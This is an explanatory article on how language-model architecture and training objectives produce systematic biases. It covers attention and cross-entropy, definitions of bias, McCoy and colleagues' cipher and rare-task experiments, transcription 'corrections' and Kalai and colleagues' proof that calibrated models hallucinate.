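# Systematic bias in language models from architecture and training objectives

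## How language models are built and trained, and three meanings of bias

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by picking likely continuations, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their mistakes systematically favor common wording, text near the start or end of the prompt (the text a user supplies), simple rules and stereotypes. The training text explains part of this. The rest has to do with how the models work. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, and the network learns some patterns more easily than others.

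*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to the human back. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, but humans walk on two, and lower back pain is one result. Language models likewise learned to predict words, but people now use them to write code and solve mathematics problems. Where this mismatch causes trouble depends on how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

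### From a sentence to the next token

Take the unfinished sentence "I wrote a". A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, units that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Here there are three. Every token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the vocabulary has 250,624 entries for five of the models and 64,256 for the smallest, which therefore needs more tokens for the same text. The network then swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. In the family's 32-billion-parameter model each vector holds 5,120 of them. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

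These vectors pass through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The 32-billion-parameter model stacks 64 layers, and each layer has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update "a", the layer multiplies the query of "a" with the key of each available token, which yields one score per token, and divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

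softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "I", "wrote" and "a" have scores of 1, 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The token "a" then receives the weighted average of the three values, so most of what it receives comes from "wrote".

A causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass from "I" to the later token "a", but not from "a" to "I", however many layers the network has.

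The other part of each layer is a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts have residual connections, which add the part's input x to its result f(x). Each part therefore passes on x + f(x), and a copy of the original vector can travel unchanged from the bottom of the stack to the top. Most designs also use a positional encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence.

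After the last layer, the program uses the vector at the final token, "a", to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities, and "waffle" and "the" low ones. No entry gets a probability of exactly zero. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. If it draws "letter", it then repeats the procedure on "I wrote a letter".

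The probability of an entire text is then a product of such steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This next-token factorisation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over texts and does not restrict which distributions can be represented.

Some recent models depart from this design. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). These layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. K3 also changes the residual connections. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), it uses learned weights to choose among at most nine vectors saved from different depths of the network, whereas a standard transformer simply adds layer outputs together. Findings about biases that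 come from standard attention or residual connections may not apply to such a model.

### Pretraining and post-training

A new network starts with random parameters. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training program then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. The quantity it pushes down is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next tokens:

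L = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the passage continues with "letter" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the position adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 0.25 it adds 1.39, and at 0.01 it adds 4.61. The sum depends only on how well the model predicted the passage, not on whether the passage is true.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code, the other on long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the project's 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took the other nine.

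Post-training turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. Olmo 3 goes through the usual three stages. It learns to imitate example answers, is tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training favours those that pass a check. Developers can use the last stage, among others, to make a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The objective changes between stages, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the loss for each in a retraining of the older OLMo 2. Training on example answers still uses cross-entropy, counted only on the assistant's tokens. The later stages use a preference loss and then a reward from an automatic checker, with a small penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model.

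It is still unclear how much of the pretrained model survives the later training stages. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more than those stages do because it lasts so much longer. Duration is weak evidence, since a few days of tuning can change which answers users see. Pretraining text also no longer consists only of what people wrote. About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic.

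### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

Inductive bias is a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no for each of the eight possible strings of three bits, and has been given the correct answers for five of them. Three strings remain, so 2³ = 8 different rules fit the data. For any one of the remaining strings, four of those rules give yes and four give no, so the data favor neither answer. A learner with no preference among the rules can only guess, but one that prefers rules depending on a single bit can choose an answer if such a rule, for example "copy the first bit", fits the five known cases.

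Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that consistency with the examples is never enough to choose a generalisation, so every learner that goes beyond its examples needs some other basis for choosing (recounted in Waters and Honenberger, 2025, *AI Biases as Asymmetries*). The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this point. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that no one can guarantee a low error on new cases without assuming something about the problem beforehand. A learner can favour some rules while still being able to represent all of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this a "soft inductive bias", and this fairly describes large neural networks.

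None of this makes any particular preference good. One of the rules that fit the five known strings gets the other three wrong, and Waters and Honenberger remark that a learner favouring it would do no better than one that gave no answer.

Systematic error is error that goes in a predictable direction and does not average out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. Random errors would not produce such a gap, because counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30. The likely reason is that people write "30" more often than "29".

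Statisticians distinguish this kind of error from variance, the scatter of an estimate around its own average. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, so a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For example, a method with no bias and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 4, while a method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 2. This happens mostly when data are scarce or noisy. Adding bias does not always help, because bias in the wrong direction can increase the error by more than the lower variance reduces it.

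Harmful bias is the use of information that is normatively unacceptable to use in a given case, such as a person's gender in a hiring decision. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity that has promised to rank applications by severity of need and then by distance. A review finds that applications from some districts were put at the bottom of the list regardless of need. Unequal treatment alone is not enough to make a decision harmfully biased. For example, a hospital should give more of a scarce resource to patients at higher risk, even though this treats people unequally.

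A model can be biased in one of these senses but not another. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 is a systematic error, but it is not unfair to anyone. A generalisation about a group can be statistically accurate and still be an unacceptable basis for a decision about one of its members. An inductive bias may lead to a systematic error, an unfair decision or a correct answer.

### A measure of how little the input matters

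Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, proposes a general measure that is neutral about harm. It starts from the everyday sense of bias as a leaning that exists before the facts of the case come in. Let a be an input and o an output. P(o | a) is the distribution of outputs given that input, and P(o) is the distribution one gets by ignoring the input. Bias is the inverse of the distance between them:

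B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, averaged over outcomes drawn from the first. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Imagine a program that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" and, over all reviews, uses each label half the time. It now reads a glowing review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. In bits, using logarithms to base 2:

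D = 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

B is then about 1.9. If the same review moves the program only to 0.6, D falls to 0.029 and B rises to about 34. If the review changes nothing, D is zero and B is infinite, which means the system follows its prior disposition regardless of the evidence.

The number measures how much the output depends on the input, not whether it should. A program that simulates a fair coin flip whatever the user types has infinite bias under this definition, even though it works correctly. A labeller that calls the glowing review negative nine times out of ten scores 1.9, the same as the accurate labeller. Resnik intends the measure to be value-free and addresses harm separately, by asking which information in the input a system may legitimately use.

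### Telling text, objective and architecture apart

A bias in a finished model can come from the training text, the objective or the architecture. McCoy and colleagues take this division from the psychologist John Anderson, who described any cognitive system by its environment, its goal and its computational limits. The sources often act together. For example, GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29 depends both on 30 being more frequent in the training text and on an objective that trains the model to reflect such frequencies. Researchers use three kinds of experiment to find out what each source contributes.

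One method is to examine a network before any training, when any preference it has must come from the architecture and the random starting parameters. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 2,000 strings of random tokens to an untrained version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recorded which token it ranked highest for each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, repeats should be rare, but one token came up 58.5 times as often as the random baseline.

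When the researchers changed the random starting parameters, the networks favoured a different token. So the architecture produces a strong preference for some token, but not for common words or stereotypes in particular. The strength of that preference also varies with the design. The most frequently predicted token made up between 2.6% and 6.75% of all predictions in small, untrained GPT-2 networks, but less than 0.1% in untrained networks of the same size built like Meta's LLaMA-2.

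Researchers test whether a bias outlives training by comparing the same design before and after. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) did this with Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. Before training, the first and last tokens of a prompt already had far more influence on the final vector than those in the middle, and the broad pattern remained after pretraining. Chowdhury measured how strongly small changes to an input token affect the output, not how often the model answers correctly.

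A second approach keeps the network and the objective fixed and varies the text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* compares two copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that were trained the same way, except that one copy's text contained extra documents. Any difference between the copies beyond chance variation in training must come from those documents. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the amount of text instead, using the same architecture in all runs but changing the number of pretraining tokens.

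The remaining approach changes one component and holds the data fixed. Li and colleagues tested the components of their untrained network separately and together. The preference for particular tokens vanished with attention alone, was clear with the MLPs alone, and was strongest with both. So the MLPs create this preference and attention amplifies it. Chowdhury removed the positional encoding from the untrained Qwen2 and found almost the same pattern of influence (a rank correlation of 0.99), which rules out positional encoding as the cause at the start of training, but not afterwards.

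Such experiments mislead when two components act jointly. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, find that the causal mask can raise the influence of early tokens and residual connections can raise the influence of the last ones, but that neither alone forces the combined pattern. Comparisons between finished models have a further weakness because the models seldom differ in only one respect. Two of the *K2-Horizon* models were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus, but one uses all its parameters for every token and the other uses only a fraction of them. They also differ in depth, width and the form of their attention, so a gap between them could come from any of these differences.

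Researchers can vary the objective in the same way, by training one architecture on one corpus with two different losses. They can also reason from the objective itself, since developers specify it fully as a formula, while the workings of a trained network remain largely obscure. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend working out what behaviour the formula should produce before testing models for it.

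## Why probable answers come more easily than correct ones

The formula for cross-entropy loss predicts one bias before anyone runs an experiment. Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the training text, and 70% of the texts complete it with a false answer and 30% with the true one. If a model gives the true answer a probability of q and the false one 1 − q, its average loss on this prompt is

L(q) = −0.3 · ln q − 0.7 · ln(1 − q)

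When 30% of the continuations are true (q = 0.3), a model that matches that split has an average loss of about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that assigns 99% probability to the true continuation has an average loss of about 3.23 nats, because its loss is 4.61 nats whenever the continuation is false, which is 70% of the time.

L is lowest at q = 0.3, the only value where its slope is zero, which requires 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q). The result holds for any number of possible continuations. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change, plus the KL divergence between the text's frequencies and the model's probabilities. The divergence is zero only when the two match. In the example, the entropy is 0.61 nats, and the model that puts 99% on the truth has a loss 2.62 nats higher.

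The probability a model gives an answer depends on how often that answer follows similar prompts in the training data. An encyclopedia's phrasing may precede the true answer more often than a forum's does, and a model can learn the difference. The output also depends on how the program picks each token. If the model gives a false answer a probability of 70%, that answer appears 70% of the time when the program draws at random from the model's probabilities, and every time when it always takes the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero.

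Conflicting texts cannot explain every error of this kind. A coded message has one right decoding, and most texts that show a decoding show the right one, so a model minimizes its loss by giving the right answer nearly all the probability. Yet language models get such tasks wrong too, and more often when the right answer is an unusual piece of text.

### Predicting failures from the training task

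McCoy and colleagues predicted this pattern by working out from a system's training where it should fail, and then tested it there. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. Many other evaluations use exams and psychological tests written for people. Someone who can decode one message in a cipher can usually decode the next, so people who write such tests have no reason to vary how ordinary the decoded sentence sounds.

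Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Bayes' rule splits the probability of a candidate decoding into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the coded message. The second, the prior, is how probable the candidate is as text in general. In a cipher, the true likelihood is one for the right decoding and zero for every other, so the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates these values and assigns a little likelihood to wrong candidates, so the prior affects its answer.

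In one decoding test, the correct text was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's likelihood is 0.9 for the sentence with "chanted" and 0.05 for the one with "changed", and that the second sentence has a prior probability 100 times as high. Multiplying each likelihood by its relative prior gives 0.9 for the right sentence and 5 for the wrong one, so the wrong sentence gets 85% of their combined probability. If the network were more precise and gave "changed" a likelihood of 0.001, the products would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the right sentence would get 90% even though the priors hadn't changed.

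McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Models should do better when the right answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones, because a network's likelihoods are noisier when it has seen few examples of a task. The probability of the input should matter less, because networks usually handle new inputs to a familiar task well enough.

The account applies even if a network does not compute the two factors separately, because Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities. It also extends beyond next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to be sensitive to how probable a string is, and any statistical learner to be sensitive to how common a task is. Their experiments therefore cannot show that a different training objective would avoid the problem.

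A model's prior is easiest to see when the input carries no information. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced them. No shift fits a random string better than another, so a model without a prior would give all 26 options (including no shift at all) the same probability. All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others. The larger of two Gemma 3 models from Google put much of its probability on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely. The results could reflect a preference for certain numerals rather than certain ciphers, and these models have at most about four billion parameters.

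### What the 2024 experiments found

McCoy and colleagues gave five models 11 tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, sorting, multiplying and forming acronyms. The models were Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, Claude 3 and two from OpenAI, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. A short, fixed procedure solves most of these tasks, whatever the words are. To vary the probability of the answer, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, then shuffled all the words except the first and last. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

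The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What differs between the cases | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

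Across five tasks and five models, the probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in all but two combinations. In one of the two, Gemini 1.0 decoded no messages, so no difference could appear. The errors were also consistent with a bias toward probable answers. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, as with "chanted", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

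Input probability had little effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect on every model's recall of public figures' birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it can only answer if the training text contained that person's date.

To test the effect of task frequency, the researchers compared seven pairs of tasks that look equally hard but differ in how often people do them. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and all five models were better at sorting words alphabetically. They were also better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 could often compute (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly on (7/5)x + 31, a similar formula that isn't a unit conversion. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 showed no clear difference on this pair.

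The pattern was clearest with shift ciphers. The most common shifts in web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of those shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. When it failed, its answer was often a famous saying. Asked to decode a message about a university professor, it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is expected if the likelihoods were nearly the same for every possible answer, because the prior alone would then determine the output.

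McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases of these tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models cannot do them. They therefore used simple prompts that asked directly for the answer, although they knew that more elaborate prompts would raise the scores. They make no strong claim about how models differ from people, because they tested no people and people also find probable sentences easier to process. They do suspect that the effect is smaller in people.

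### What written-out steps change

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied how this affects a model's ability to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They encoded seven-letter strings that ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 answered directly, it decoded none of the strings for most shift sizes. When it decoded one letter per line and then gave the whole word, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

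The Bayesian account suggests why writing out steps helps. Real words that resemble a nonsense string have far higher priors than the string itself, so the model may produce one of them instead. A single letter on its own line has no such high-prior alternative. Once the model has written the letters, they become part of the input, and the last step is little more than copying them.

When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. Producing more tokens before the answer did not help unless they included the letters.

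Even with written steps, GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 26% for the least probable strings, which were nonsense, to 70% for the most probable, which were common words. Nearly all of this gap arose when GPT-4 turned the letters it had written out into a final answer. Those letters spelled the right string in 16 of 100 cases for both common words and nonsense. A model that has written S, T, A and Z may answer "STAY", which is right if the Z was a mistake and wrong otherwise. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 spelled out 21 of 100 nonsense strings correctly but then gave a different final answer for 14 of them.

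Prabhakar and colleagues also found signs of ordinary calculation. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as one would expect if each extra place added a chance of error and the model could count in either direction. GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters in the wrong direction. This doesn't affect the answer in rot-13, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter, so part of rot-13's advantage may have nothing to do with how common it is. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when GPT-4 answered directly, it did far better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2, and shifting in the wrong direction gives a wrong answer in both cases.

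Whether the problem used letters or numbers mattered most. With numbers in place of letters and the task otherwise the same, GPT-4's chain of thought was almost always right. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic that a shift cipher requires, but often failed to do it when the problem used letters.

### Training on checked answers

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, but reinforcement learning on checked answers changes what training rewards. If an automatic checker awards 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one on the earlier prompt with the 70/30 split, the average reward is q, the probability that the model gives the true answer. The average reward is therefore highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy was lowest at q = 0.3.

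The pretrained probabilities still matter, because training can only reinforce an answer that the model produces. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3, eight attempts will include it at least once 94% of the time. If its probability is 0.001, eight attempts will include it only 0.8% of the time, and the rest of the time there is no right answer to reinforce.

Some developers subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from a reference version, and this penalty also favours answers that were already probable. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that version, the optimal model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a right answer that started at 0.3 ends at about 0.98, but one that started at 0.001 ends at about 0.13. A smaller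 β narrows the gap, at least for answers that the model finds at all. This kind of training should therefore weaken the preference for probable text without removing it.

OpenAI trained o1, a reasoning model from 2024, by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought that users do not see. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview version on a subset of the earlier tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did much better than its predecessors on many of them, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

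The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. On the original five pairs that the researchers repeated, o1 scored about equally well on the common and rare tasks. This was partly a ceiling effect, because both scores were close to 100%. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes sorting harder, o1 again sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the answers were less probable.

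OpenAI hides o1's reasoning steps but reports how many tokens they take. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but the second-letter version took far more tokens. A model can therefore be almost equally accurate on two tasks and still need more computation, and so more time and money, for the less common one.

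The study cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since OpenAI has not published how else o1 differs from earlier models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference may survive because the model favours probable text when writing each step, as GPT-4 did, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. Models have since produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, so the bias makes unlikely outputs harder, but not impossible, to produce.

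### Rare tasks for newer models

Later tests of these predictions mostly use other tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared models on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is less common in text than the Caesar cipher. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, did better still. Training on reasoning is evidently not the only way to improve on rare tasks.

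Models still had trouble with unfamiliar notation in 2025. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model tested did best on logic problems whose variables were single letters, as is usual in textbooks, and worst when the names were random 20-character strings. Long names also take more tokens and are harder to copy correctly, so rarity may be only part of the reason. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) avoids that difficulty by rewording probability problems while keeping their structure. Recent models still behaved differently depending on the wording and on how much reasoning they were set to do before answering.

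Programming offers a wider contrast. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages deliberately designed to be awkward. The code-sharing site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and 125 under Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the rare languages, even with several attempts and error messages. The gap overstates the effect of rarity, because Brainfuck is harder than Python even for a programmer who knows both well.

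These scores also depend heavily on what the model is allowed to do. In Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, models could edit files and run code as often as they liked before submitting an answer. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Whitespace, after solving none in that language in the earlier tests. Weaker models gained less, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

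The two strongest models often avoided writing Brainfuck, the rare language, directly. They wrote Python programs that generated it, tested the result and corrected the Python. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for GPT-5.4. As with the cipher in numbers, the models succeeded by turning a rare task into a common one, but they still had difficulty writing the rare language directly.

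### When the right answer is an unlikely text

Copying is a good test of whether models still drift towards probable outputs, because the user supplies the right answer in full. Plain text causes little trouble, and *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models accurately copy even random strings, which are among the least probable text. The prior has little influence there because the input determines each character and copying is a very familiar operation. The same models failed on repetitive strings. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced an answer of 79,984 characters. After a long run of b's, another b is always a likely continuation, and nothing nearby shows how many have been copied.

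Models can also replace what is written with something more probable when they read text from an image. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on printed pages and asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. Some systems turned "prbolem" back into "problem". When GPT-5.4-mini made an error on a word with scrambled letters, it restored the original word 24% of the time. The share was zero for Gemini-3-Flash and for two older text-recognition programs without a large language model. Lee and colleagues also studied one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, more closely. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words but none of the words whose letters they had replaced at random, because a random string leaves no likely word to restore.

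Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, ran a stricter version with handwritten arithmetic. They built false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from people's recorded pen strokes and counted how often a model wrote the correct result, 333, instead of 533. A model that misreads digits would sometimes do this by accident, so they measured how often each model confused one digit with another when a meaningless triangle replaced the sign between the numbers. They then calculated how many accidental corrections to expect.

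Nine of ten open models made far more corrections than expected. GPT-6 Luna made 31, against 4.0 expected. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6, which barely passed the researchers' threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few for a firm conclusion either way. These three models made corrections in only about 1% to 3% of readings, but a teacher who used such a model for marking would sometimes see a pupil's mistake turned into a right answer.

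This evidence only partly fits the Bayesian account. When the open models received the same false equations as typed text, they corrected at most 0.7% of them, as expected if the prior matters only when the input leaves some doubt. But about half of the corrections to handwriting involved digits that the same model read correctly without the surrounding arithmetic. Some models reported the written digit correctly and then changed it when writing out the equation in the same reply, much as GPT-4 had departed from its own letters. The test also does not show whether the models favoured true equations because these are common in text or because the models had computed the product.

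Attempts to remove the tendency either fell short or made the models less accurate at transcription. Instructing the models to transcribe exactly what is on the page, even if the equation is wrong, reduced corrections in all ten open models, but six still exceeded the threshold. Showing each symbol separately brought six models below it. But models also use the surrounding arithmetic to read unclear digits, and without it the share of true equations they transcribed perfectly fell by 24 to 85 percentage points. Further training on handwritten equations brought one of three models below the threshold with no loss on true equations, but all three became worse at transcribing other mathematical expressions. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama included such expressions in the training, the models no longer got worse at transcribing them. Corrections still became rarer, but no longer by enough to meet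 their standard for a successful remedy.

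## Why error-free training text still produces false statements

In the earlier example with a 70/30 split, the false answers came from the training text. Removing every falsehood from that text would stop a model from repeating them, but the model would still make up other plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that fit their training text well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) revises the proof.

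In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The proof has to account for models that never make such mistakes. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only recites documents from error-free training text. But both predict new text poorly, and pretraining rewards predicting it well. A model that perfectly copied the source of the text would also make no errors, but learning to do so would take far too much data. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask how many falsehoods a model must produce if it predicts text well after seeing a limited sample.

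### Turning a language model into a judge of validity

The argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Each plausible statement is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E). Half of the test examples come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. An unmodified language model can take this test by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

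Theorem 1 links the model's score on this test to what it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the model labels wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold and the share of the text source that consists of those same statements.

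Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training sample covers 80 of them. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model memorizes the 80 birthdays and gives each a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over all 365 dates. Each of these dates therefore gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model labels them all invalid, including the 20 true ones. Valid statements make up half of the test, and the model mislabels a fifth of them, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

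The term |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the model and the source both assign 80% probability to the known birthdays. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since the model guesses 20% of the time and 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that the model labels as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the rate at which the model generates errors as to its misclassification rate.

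The other kind is a valid statement below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up a share b of the text source, and so b/2 of the test. At least b − δ of the model's output then lies below the threshold, by the definition of δ. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to this share, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

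Theorem 2 extends the result to models that answer prompts. The term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The proof applies to any system that assigns probabilities to texts, not only to transformers or to models that write one token at a time. Changing the architecture therefore cannot remove this source of error as long as δ stays small.

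### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. δ measures the calibration of the model's probabilities at only one threshold. A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ does not require much knowledge.

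Minimizing cross-entropy loss pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the text but only 70% of the model's output. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. The average loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − 0.8 · ln s + ln(0.7s + 0.3)

At s = 1 the slope is −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, so raising s slightly reduces the loss. The size of the slope is δ, whatever the two shares are. If δ is not zero, rescaling can still reduce the model's loss, provided that its parameters allow it.

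This argument concerns the average loss over the text source, not over the training sample. A model trained repeatedly on the same documents can keep lowering its loss on them while its predictions for new text get worse.

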